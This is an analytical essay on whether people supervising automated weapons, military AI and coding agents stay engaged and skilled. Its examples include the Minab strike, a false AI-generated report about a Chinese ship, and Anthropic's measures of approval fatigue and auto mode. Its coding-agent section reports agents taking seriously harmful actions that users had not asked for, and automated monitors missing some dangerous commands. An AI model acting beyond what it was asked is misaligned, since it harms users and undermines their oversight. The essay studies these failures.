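On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

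Nearly every account of the strike mentions outdated intelligence. Military Times reports that, according to CNN's sources, Central Command drew up the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that the agency had not updated to show the school. The building was in a Revolutionary Guard compound. Albergotti writes that newer satellite images showed extra walls and a separate entrance, and that the school appeared in public sources, including business listings. A reviewer who saw only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the building was a military site.

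The accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the error. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed the people who compiled the target list and argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. That holds only if the software compares recent images or searches public sources, because a program that relied on the same old database would have repeated the mistake. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Both accounts could be true, because Maven may have recommended a site that people had put on the list years earlier.

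In September, Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. Investigators had found flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline overstates the finding, which lists AI as one of several causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. This is consistent with the review, because the software could have worked as designed while people relied on it too much.

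The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but had released no results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek reported that it still had released none by 26 November. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, we still wouldn't know whether that person asked any questions before agreeing.

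An engaged reviewer might have taken a few seconds to ask how old the picture was. Somebody may already have noticed the problem. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found an intelligence analyst's note identifying the site as a school. Others missed the note, and the military's databases did not share information with each other. If that is right, the strike resembles the loss of the Gettysburg's jet, where people who had recognised the aircraft could not get word to the person who decided to fire. More conscientious approvers would have helped only if they had looked for a note they didn't know existed.

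In 2025 the Trump administration also ended a strategy, launched in 2022, that called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the strategy would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the following year. Because the government had cut the staff who asked about civilians, it was likely to ask about them less, whatever AI contributed.

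Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). By then Central Command was tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

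A system that flags a ten-year-old image could well have prevented the Minab strike. But the upgrade has Maven do a check that an engaged reviewer would have done, and reviewers who know Maven has already checked may feel even less need to do it themselves. The upgrade could still save lives if Maven checks more reliably than tired people do. That depends on what the new check can detect, which neither Central Command nor Palantir has shown publicly.

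### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that the intelligence report was false. One of CNN's sources said that it "almost started a war". Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials called the operation off.

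Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, explains how the error spread:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
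4. The report circulated through the military, and its familiar format apparently made the finding look like ordinary intelligence work.

The people preparing to board the ship may have taken their responsibility very seriously, since stopping nuclear components from reaching a country at war is a strong reason to act. They had no obvious way to know that a chatbot had produced the claim, so they had no particular reason to doubt it. The officers who used Lavender at least knew that a machine had chosen the target.

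Accounts differ on how the error came to light. According to Schuler, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also credits officials. But The Jerusalem Post's *‘Entirely false’ AI-generated intelligence report ‘almost started a war’ with China* says that a Special Operations Command analyst found the error, and Keating writes that CNN's report does not establish exactly how anyone found it. The Jerusalem Post may have confused the analyst who used the chatbot with whoever found the mistake.

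If Schuler is right, the check worked because people went back to the raw intelligence, which +972's sources say officers using Lavender did not have to do. They also had more time than a Patriot crew, since a cargo ship is slow and a boarding takes preparation. Boarding a Chinese ship was also unusual and obviously risky, which gave senior officials a reason to double-check. A house in Gaza on a list of thousands would not attract the same attention. So this case is good evidence that people can still catch a machine's error when the stakes seem exceptional, but weak evidence about what they do when they review a hundred targets a day.

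The analyst, who could see the raw material, had the best chance to stop the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. AI makes it easier for them to be confident while seeing less of the source. In January 2026, researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using chatbots spent less and less time scrutinising the results, according to Defense One (2026). These users sometimes relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". If intelligence analysts behave similarly, they may start to disengage well before a target reaches the person who approves it.

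### Crews who watch one person for days

Drone crews also kill from far away through a screen, but they often see much more of the people they may kill. A crew may follow one man for days, learn when he takes his children to school, fire a missile at him and then keep the camera on the site to see who died. If working through a screen were enough to make people indifferent, these crews would feel little.

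Some of them do report distress. A survey published in 2014 by the psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3 per cent of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). This was below the 10 to 18 per cent that the researchers cited for troops returning from deployment, but above the rate of less than 1 per cent in drone operators' medical records. Many operators with symptoms may therefore never have sought help, so medical records alone could understate how much the work troubles them.

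The lower rate of PTSD among drone crews than among returning troops doesn't show that the crews cared less about killing. Soldiers on deployment also fear for their own lives and see friends die, either of which can cause PTSD. Pilots of crewed aircraft are a closer comparison. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, who studied Air Force medical records in 2013, found no significant difference in rates of mental health problems between the two groups of pilots after adjusting for age, deployments and other factors.

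It is also hard to tell how much of the distress has to do with killing. In earlier Air Force surveys of burnout, drone crews mostly blamed long hours, changing shifts and staff shortages, which nurses on rotating night shifts might also blame. The PTSD figure is better evidence that some crew members found what they saw or did disturbing, but it doesn't show that they questioned their orders more often or refused more strikes.

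### Distance, or what a person can see?

A drone crew in Nevada may know the daily routine of a man on the other side of the world, while an Israeli officer approving Lavender's targets in neighboring Gaza might know little more than that the target was male. Physical distance can't explain this difference. Better explanations are what each task let them see and how long they had to look.

The comparison can't establish that seeing more made the crews more engaged, because the two groups differed in other ways. They served in different armies under different rules. The drone crews fired the weapon themselves, while the Israeli officers authorised others to fire. Many of the Israelis had also just lived through the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which may have hardened their attitude towards anyone the system marked. Nobody has given both groups the same questionnaire, either.

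A better test would give two groups of officers the same proposed targets, some of them wrong. One group would get a name and the machine's score for each target, while the other would also get an hour of video of the house and the people in it. Both groups would sit in the same building, so that distance didn't affect the results. If the second group asked more about who else was there and refused more of the wrong targets, that would show that what officers see matters. The researchers would also have to tell both groups how much time they had, in case the video helped only by slowing officers down.

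More information does not always lead to a better decision. On 29 August 2021, an American drone team in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours because they thought its driver was helping to prepare a bombing. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The team misunderstood what they saw, but they may have been fully engaged, and even afraid for the crowds they were trying to protect at Kabul airport.

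Images of suffering may not be enough either, since Holbrook's participants deferred to random advice after looking at pictures of civilians. Those pictures did not show who was at any particular target. Knowing that bombs kill children can make people want to be careful, but they can't be careful about a particular house without information about it.

### Does automated targeting erode moral agency?

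In their 2023 article *Crimes of Dispassion*, Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons harm the people who use them as well as those they target. They say history's worst killings were often systematic, with people following a procedure more than acting from rage. They therefore dispute the claim, often made by supporters of these weapons, that killing without emotion is an improvement. They expect autonomous weapons to encourage people to see the targets as worth less and to erode the moral agency of those who kill, meaning their capacity to make a moral decision and take responsibility for it.

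The accounts of Lavender from +972's sources fit this argument well, even though Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon. A process that checks only whether a target is male leaves out most of what makes the target a particular person and gives the officer little to decide. Because the argument doesn't require the officer to be cruel, it is more convincing than one that blames a few bad people.

But a systematic process can also restrain killing, and soldiers acting on anger alone, as some did at My Lai, are hardly a better model. The lawyers who review Central Command's target list follow a procedure, and Albergotti's sources say the lawyers would have removed the Minab site if anyone had identified it as a school. The programme that the Trump administration ended was also a procedure. The deciding factor seems to be whether the procedure makes somebody look for civilians, a step that an army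 can include or leave out.

Renic and Schwarz's claim about erosion also implies a change over time, and there is little evidence of that so far. B. and the artillery targeter both described becoming less careful, but nobody has tested a group of officers over time. Israel's permissive rules on casualties might have led to quick approvals even if the target list had been handwritten. To separate the effect of the rules from that of the software, a researcher would have to compare units under the same rules, with and without the software.

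### Sparing soldiers moral injury

Moral injury is the lasting guilt or shame that people may feel after doing something that violates their own moral beliefs, or failing to prevent it. In *A Taste of Armageddon* (2022), Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar acknowledge that autonomous weapons could in principle spare some soldiers this injury by taking over more of the killing. That would be a real gain, because a drone operator who lawfully kills a dangerous man after watching him play with his children may suffer for years without having done anything wrong, and that suffering is not good in itself.

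The argument is strongest where a person adds nothing to the decision. Suppose software identifies a missile launcher in an empty desert and a hundred experts would all approve the strike. Making a soldier first watch a long video of the launcher's crew would distress the soldier without protecting anyone. Supporters of autonomous weapons could fairly ask critics how many soldiers they would harm to preserve an attitude.

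The case for shielding officers from distressing information is weaker when that information also reveals a mistake. A video of children entering a building would upset an officer who was about to approve a strike on it, but would also give that officer a reason to stop. Removing the video would spare the officer only until the truth came out. An army does better to prevent the wrongful strike, which protects both the civilians and the officer. It could also let officers see who is there before a strike but excuse them from watching the aftermath, although somebody would still have to watch it to find out whether the machine was right.

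Approving a machine's recommendation may also fail to spare the officer the moral burden of a strike. The officer still consented to it, and may learn from a newspaper months later who was in the building. An officer who had asked questions could at least remember trying to find out. Pentagon investigators have interviewed service members involved in the Minab strike, but the Pentagon has not published what they said.

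## What new skills have military supervisors gained, and under what conditions?

Air defence crews have learned to run very complicated systems, and since 2003 the US Army has also taught its Patriot crews to question the system's output. There is good evidence that crews can run the systems, but little on whether they have become better at spotting the systems' mistakes, because neither the Army nor the Navy seems to publish a measure of it.

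### The case for reskilling

Automation lets military supervisors do some things that nobody could do by hand, such as intercepting a ballistic missile, so they gained these abilities without losing older ones. Patriot's radar can track more than 100 potential targets, and its control station typically has three operators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). Those operators need skills that earlier gunners did not.

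In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that the debate about autonomous weapons has focused too much on the last moments of a strike. People also control a weapon by designing it, giving it a mission and deciding when and where to use it. Deveraux wants planners to set the weapon's flight path, the area where it may attack, the targets it may engage in each phase of an operation, and how long it may go without human contact. Planners would practise these skills on every mission, whereas a supervisor who waits to stop a mistake seldom gets any practice.

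Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) propose a different new skill in *War Elephants*. They compare the supervisor of a combat AI to a mahout, who controlled a war elephant while other soldiers fought from its back. Their "AI operator" would leave the fighting to others and watch several AI models at work. If one began to behave oddly, the operator would switch to another or turn the AI off.

Both works are proposals, and neither tests whether people can learn these skills. Feldman and colleagues also want an AI "proxy" to learn from the operators and take over when jamming cuts them off, but someone would then have to be able to judge the proxy. Plans made in advance can also fail. In 2003, commanders had planned to keep Patriot's launchers on standby as a precaution, and a misunderstanding of that precaution led to the loss of the F-18.

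### Three skills

Running a system means setting its rules and limits, choosing its mode and keeping it working. Judging its outputs means telling right classifications from wrong ones. Doing the task unaided means working out the answer without the machine. A Patriot operator could enter every setting correctly, yet accept a false track and have no idea how to identify an aircraft if the software failed. A single pass mark would not show which of these skills the operator has.

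### Running the system

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers for the Army-sponsored study *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. They found that the Army taught and graded operation of the Patriot system mainly as the correct handling of settings. A soldier might know which tab to adjust after a particular message but not how the adjustment affected the system.

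Tests suggest that crews learn these procedures well enough to hit their targets. In tests that ended in November 2017, Patriot intercepted all five targets with a new software version, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. When Patriot's radar developed a fault in an October 2012 test, the operators got the system back online in time to engage, DOT&E reported. But in both reports, DOT&E was still asking the Army to launch targets unannounced within longer time windows, so the crews probably had a good idea of when to expect one.

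DOT&E found in 2017, however, that training "remained inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", as it had been in tests of three earlier software versions. According to DOT&E, some operations with the earliest of those versions required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The problem was worse in the test that ended in January 2013 because the Army had just moved many experienced operators to units about to deploy. Before the 2017 test, DOT&E reported that there was no money to fix the training and that managers had accepted the risk to the test results.

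These findings come from outside the Army and support Hawley's complaints about training, although he may be describing some of the same tests. It is unclear from DOT&E's unclassified summaries whether the operators struggled to run the system or to judge it.

### Judging its outputs

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right, which Hawley considers perhaps its most important change. It increased oversight of the decision to fire and added similar incidents to training. Instructors encourage trainees to query the system and teach them how to confirm a classification or find a reason to doubt it.

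Hawley also reports that by 2017 courses and unit training had not become much longer, the Army had mostly added the new lessons to an old curriculum, and operators still moved on quickly. The operators Drzymala and colleagues interviewed averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 years for the trainers. This may help explain why crews kept repeating the errors of 2003 when tests departed from the script.

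The Army no longer uses automatic mode because of past friendly fire, according to the Congressional Research Service, so an operator now has to judge and approve every shot. This gives the crew a chance to catch each mistaken shot, but the operator sees the machine's answer before forming their own judgment. It is also unclear how crews handle ballistic missiles, which Hawley says require more automation than semi-automatic mode provides.

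Drzymala and colleagues asked the soldiers to rank eight problems by how badly each could affect a mission, with 8 as the worst. The soldiers ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works highest, with an average of 6.9. Automation bias ranked second from the bottom, with an average of 3.0. Most soldiers said the Army had stressed the consequences of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply go along with the system. The warrant officers who specialise in air defence systems were more worried about this bias than other soldiers.

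The low ranking may mean that the training worked, or that people who know less about the system are less able to see how it could mislead them. Drzymala and colleagues interpreted the pattern the second way, but their groups were too small to settle the question. In either case, soldiers' confidence that they would resist a wrong recommendation does not show that they can.

Ordinary evaluations would not show whether a crew had supervisory skill. Drzymala and colleagues recommended standard measures of that skill because evaluators often relied on outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile and avoided hitting a friendly aircraft. If the machine makes no mistakes during an exercise, a crew can get a perfect outcome by approving everything. The soldiers also disagreed about whether evaluators observed situation awareness directly or inferred it.

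Much of the knowledge that helps with judging comes from outside the courses. Soldiers said they had taught themselves a lot of what they knew about the system, particularly on deployment, when they had the time and the equipment. They also practise staying alert mainly on deployment, because crews rarely do long watches at home. An operator who has passed every course but never deployed may therefore lack both this knowledge and practice at staying alert.

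### Doing the task unaided

A Patriot crew can do part of its task by hand, identifying a track from its movement and from other units' reports. Most of the soldiers thought identification was manageable as long as they followed procedure, partly because no one has to do it alone. They expected trouble when operators knew little about how different tracks move, or when a crew lost its main communications and had to use back-up methods.

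Neither Hawley nor Drzymala and colleagues describe crews practising with the computer's classification hidden, so it is hard to say whether this skill has declined. Such an exercise would cost little compared with a flight test, and it would show whether operators can make their own classification to compare with the computer's.

### Practice in the Red Sea

Navy crews have recently had far more practice in combat than Patriot crews had in 2003. Vice Admiral McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, told a naval conference that the destroyer USS Carney had been in 55 engagements during a 235-day deployment (McLane, 2025, *Status of the Force Address as delivered*). That is five times the number Hawley gives for Patriot in the whole 2003 war.

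The total for the fleet depends on what one counts. Navy ships, aircraft and submarines engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles in the first 15 months, according to The War Zone's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) gives 380 separate engagements for ships alone, but this is probably the number of rounds they fired, since their 220 missiles and 160 shells add up to exactly 380. Janes reported 770 "total engagements" for one carrier group in nine months, including "non-kinetic" ones, presumably jamming. Kilby, the Navy's acting chief, told the Senate in 2025 only that the Navy had defeated "hundreds" of drones and missiles.

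McLane also said that ships fired about two rounds at each incoming missile. At that rate, 380 rounds would mean about 190 targets, and the two friendly jets that Gettysburg fired at would be about 1 per cent of the total. The comparable share for Patriot in 2003, from Hawley's figures, is 18 per cent. The Navy estimate is rough because the two-round average may not hold for shells, and the two shots at the jets amount to a single failure. It also leaves out the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone.

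Whether crews improved with experience is harder to establish, but they did get feedback faster. TWZ reported that the Navy took about 40 days to analyse the data from an engagement early in the fighting, and about 48 hours by January 2025. Instructors used the results in exercises and in a "Red Sea Syllabus" for crews about to deploy. Carney's captain went on to help train other ships. Vallor would recognise this feedback as the kind of correction that builds judgement, although some of the lessons were about how to operate the equipment.

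Navy leaders credit the training. The captain of the destroyer Mason said support from the Navy's tactical experts had allowed the crew to adapt, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Red Sea experience is changing warfare education* (2024). In USNI News' *Pyle*, the Navy's director of surface warfare said ten years and $6 billion of investment in training were paying off. Both may be right, but officers have an incentive to praise their own crews and programmes, and neither compared error rates.

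The Truman strike group provides slightly better evidence. Gettysburg fired on the jets within about ten days of the carrier's arrival in the Red Sea. The group intercepted around 160 drones and missiles over five months there, according to The Jerusalem Post, and the Navy's investigations of the deployment describe no second friendly-fire shooting. That record fits with crews learning from experience, but the Navy had also replaced Gettysburg's captain, and after the accident everyone had a strong reason to check the IFF.

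### The Navy's changes after Gettysburg

Navy officers told The War Zone that they had started 15 initiatives across the combat training organisation and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The software fixes should reduce the system's errors, and the training should help people catch those that remain. The officers did not list the initiatives, so it is unclear how many teach sailors to judge the system rather than operate it.

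Crews can also miss faults when they learn from successful engagements. Gettysburg's watchstanders still did not know about the IFF fault after the fleet had been fighting for more than a year. Reviewing how a crew correctly shot down a missile may reveal nothing about whether the ship would recognise a friendly jet.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, admitted that he had failed to assess the strike group's total risk. He wrote that a better assessment "would have inspired a questioning attitude and more effective backup", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A working IFF system would have removed one of the main causes of the accident, but crews would still need to learn to ask whether the system is working. The Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, so outsiders cannot check whether the retraining addresses them.

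McLane had announced a longer-term plan three weeks after the shootdown. The Navy is creating career-long training paths for every sailor who stands a tactical watch, and will use data to predict when each sailor needs a refresher. This could help with skills that fade without use. But no training plan can quickly make up for a shortage of people, and McLane also said that the surface fleet was short 8,179 junior sailors and that it takes ten years on average to make a chief petty officer.

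### Hawley's conditions for prudent use

Hawley does not oppose highly automated weapons, because there are attacks that people could not handle without them. He sets three conditions for using them prudently:

1. Users accept that the system can fail. Crews learn from experience when to trust it and when to look harder, and they don't assume that a good record in one situation carries over to another.
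2. Crews build expertise on hard cases. Training has to stretch their understanding of the system, because rote drills produce operators who are as brittle as the software.
3. Developers test designs with users early and revise them. The Pentagon usually fixes the requirements first and leaves most of the evaluation until the system is nearly complete, when there is little time or money to change it.

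The Army has made the most progress in accepting that Patriot can fail and less on expertise, as DOT&E's findings on training confirm. DOT&E also gives an example of the problem with development. Patriot's radar fell short of its reliability requirement, but because of the schedule, the system went into its main operational test before the Army could replace the radar.

Training on hard cases may be the most difficult condition to meet. Hawley doubts that simulators and routine training can fully prepare people for extreme situations, when skilled intervention matters most. A hard case also becomes easier each time a crew sees it, so instructors have to keep inventing new ones. Deveraux proposes a formal qualification for operators of autonomous weapons, with classroom study and graded simulator missions. The qualification could become another certificate that people earn by rote unless examiners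 kept changing the missions.

The conditions also depend on each other. Developers need expert users to point out a design's flaws, and an army that keeps moving its operators to other jobs will have few such users.

### High-reliability organisations

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe use the term "high-reliability organisations" for those that do dangerous and unpredictable work for years with very few serious failures. Hawley's examples are nuclear submarines, the flight decks of aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. People in these organisations watch for small errors and correct them before they grow. Hawley calls this attitude "intelligent wariness".

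Hawley writes that Patriot units did not qualify in 2003 and still did not in 2017. He doesn't compare them with submarines point by point, but his other criticisms explain his judgment. Crews have no reason to be wary if the army tells them to trust a system without question, and operators who soon leave the job lack the experience to recognise a small error as a sign of something worse.

Copying the better organisations would be hard. Several had to build their own culture, which often put them at odds with their parent organisation, and a Patriot battalion that tried to keep its operators for ten years would have to fight the Army's personnel system. Flight-deck crews also have the advantage of launching and recovering aircraft so often that mistakes show up quickly. Submarines are a more encouraging example for Patriot because their crews also stand long watches waiting for rare emergencies.

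High reliability does not spread automatically between units. Carrier decks are one of Hawley's model workplaces, yet the cruiser Gettysburg fired at jets that were about to land on the carrier in its own strike group. Researchers also tend to apply the label "high reliability" to organisations with good safety records, some of which may have been lucky.

### Does running a system teach people to judge it?

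The soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed thought that supervising autonomous weapons could build new skills if operators learned how the system works. An operator who understands the system will notice odd information and question it, while others may not realise that a maintenance fault is making threats harder to identify.

But this understanding goes well beyond following procedures, and soldiers said it took a lot of training after certification. The 2017 tests also suggest this, because Patriot hit all its targets even though DOT&E considered the training inadequate for complex engagements. Knowing why a setting matters probably helps people judge the system much more than knowing which setting to choose.

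That conclusion rests on interviews and broad findings from tests, without scores for individual skills. A direct test would score each crew separately on running a simulated air defence and on catching wrong classifications without rejecting right ones. The case for reskilling would be much stronger if the crews that ran the system best also judged its classifications best, even when they faced new faults. Researchers could then teach some crews why the system behaves as it does, give others the same number of hours of extra drill, and compare how much each group's judgment improved.

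The Navy may already have much of the data, because it reconstructs engagements in the Red Sea from the ships' records. Its analysts could count how often crews overruled Aegis and how often they were right to do so, and compare each crew's first weeks in the region with its last. They would have to include tracks that nobody fired at, because nearly all the friendly aircraft are among them.

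## Are people who oversee AI agents losing the ability to do so?

Many software developers now supervise AI agents every working day, so researchers can study far more decisions by developers than by air-defence crews. Records of real use show that people approve nearly everything a coding agent asks to do, and when researchers planted dangerous commands in a test, people approved most of those too. Several trials suggest that people learning a skill learn less when they let AI do the work. It is much less clear whether experienced overseers have lost skills, because the evidence is mainly self-reported.

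### What an overseer of a coding agent does

A coding agent reads files, writes code and runs commands to reach a goal that its overseer sets in ordinary language. The overseer also approves or refuses actions along the way and reviews the result. The overseer is usually also the user, who wants the work finished. Depending on the agent's settings, the overseer may be in the loop or on the loop.

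Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. On average, each instruction led the agent to take about ten actions and produce 2,400 words of output, which is a lot for a user to check.

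Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and cut large tasks into pieces that were easier to check. They rarely watched it work and did most of their checking afterwards. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

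### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Reliable oversight takes attention, awareness of what the agent is doing, and enough expertise to judge it.
2. Agents produce more material than people can follow, and ask for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve.
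3. People who hand work to AI for a long time get less practice at the work and at thinking critically about it, so their skills fade or never form.
4. They therefore become less able to step in, especially in the rare cases that demand the most skill.
5. If developers treat careless approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce work that people approve without thinking, which weakens oversight further.

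The second step has the best evidence involving AI agents. Evidence for the third comes mostly from other kinds of work, including research on essay writing and an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. The fourth largely extends Bainbridge's argument about automated plants to agents by analogy. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop in the fifth step "potential".

Their slogan also combines two different causes. One is fatigue from reading hundreds of requests, which comes from the oversight itself and would improve with sleep. The other is loss of skill, which sleep would not fix. A programmer who no longer writes code would get out of practice even if nobody oversaw the agent.

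Some of the evidence for the third step is weaker than it sounds. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people may simply have needed less effort because they had help, as people do when they use a calculator for long division, without becoming worse at writing.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user had switched this off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. The company says that approving so many requests leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share had reached 97 per cent by August 2026.

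A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the requests are for routine, harmless commands. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Evidently they still judge the agent's work, and they may be saving their attention for the decisions that matter most. But a user can reject a plan without finding an error in it, because they prefer another approach.

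Anthropic's experiment is better evidence, because the researchers knew which requests were dangerous. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode, in which a separate AI model instead of a person checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

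Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Even if everyone had done as well as the early group, they would still have approved about 83 per cent of them. The decline may also partly reflect differences between testers. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

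The testers may not have read the command, or they may have read it without seeing the danger, which would suggest they lacked expertise. Anthropic could have found out which by showing them the command again afterwards and asking what it would do. The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs, although they knew someone was evaluating them. A developer working on a company's customer database might read more carefully.

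People who click through an agent's approval prompts in everyday use may sometimes be deferring sensibly to a machine that is rarely wrong. That may be reasonable on a hobby project with backed-up files, but it is too risky when one command could permanently destroy data.

Anthropic also re-examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In sessions where people approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This suggests that people approve actions carelessly outside the experiment too. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskier projects.

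Many users had already stopped approving individual commands before Anthropic offered an automated check to do it for them. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without their approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated check in March, and in August the company made it the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

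Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but points out that auto mode let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the automated check missed 17 per cent.

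The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users of auto mode will get little practice at this, though approving 97 per cent of requests with barely a glance also gave little practice.

### Do experienced users stop watching?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new users of Claude Code with experienced ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction.)

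The company thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user checks each action in advance and so has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users are on the loop by choice and still paying attention, which counts against the view that they are simply losing the ability to supervise.

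Users' reasons for interrupting give this interpretation some support. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, which usually takes some understanding of the work. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can notice that from the running time alone, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated unusually long running times as a warning sign. So more interruptions don't necessarily mean that people are watching closely.

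Anthropic also acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some of the change may just be people adjusting their settings, since the product originally asked for approval by default. The comparison covers only people who signed up since 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February, a user had to average about five a day, and users that active may have supervised differently from the beginning.

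Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Sensible trust explains the drop well, because a better agent needs less correction. But we can't tell from these figures whether staff would still have noticed the errors that remained.

### Trusting the plan and the tests

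Reviewing finished work is harder when somebody else did it. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said they felt increasingly distant from code they had not written. One took a long time to change a font size because they first had to work out how the agent's code fitted together. An agent asked to fix one problem might also change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

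Mitchell and colleagues, who draw on these interviews, report that some developers responded with shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Passi is an author of both papers, so they are not independent.

The developers who took these shortcuts lacked the knowledge of the program that they would have picked up by writing it. The shortcuts do not show that they had lost any skill, since even a good programmer needs a while to understand a colleague's code when first opening it. The problem is closer to poor situation awareness than to deskilling, and careful reading can fix it, though this uses up some of the time the agent saved.

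Whether the shortcuts are sensible depends on what they leave unchecked. Reading a plan is a good way to find out whether the agent has understood the goal, but it doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying out the plan. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and some of these developers had the agent write the tests as well. At first, one researcher saw the shortcuts as risky and the other saw them as a way of coping. They eventually agreed to call them imperfect but necessary.

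The interviews can't show how common the shortcuts are or how many errors they let through. Most of the developers worked for one company, and all were heavy users of agents much weaker than today's. Researchers could plant a fault that appears in the code but not in the plan or the test results, and count how many reviewers find it.

### The paradox of supervision

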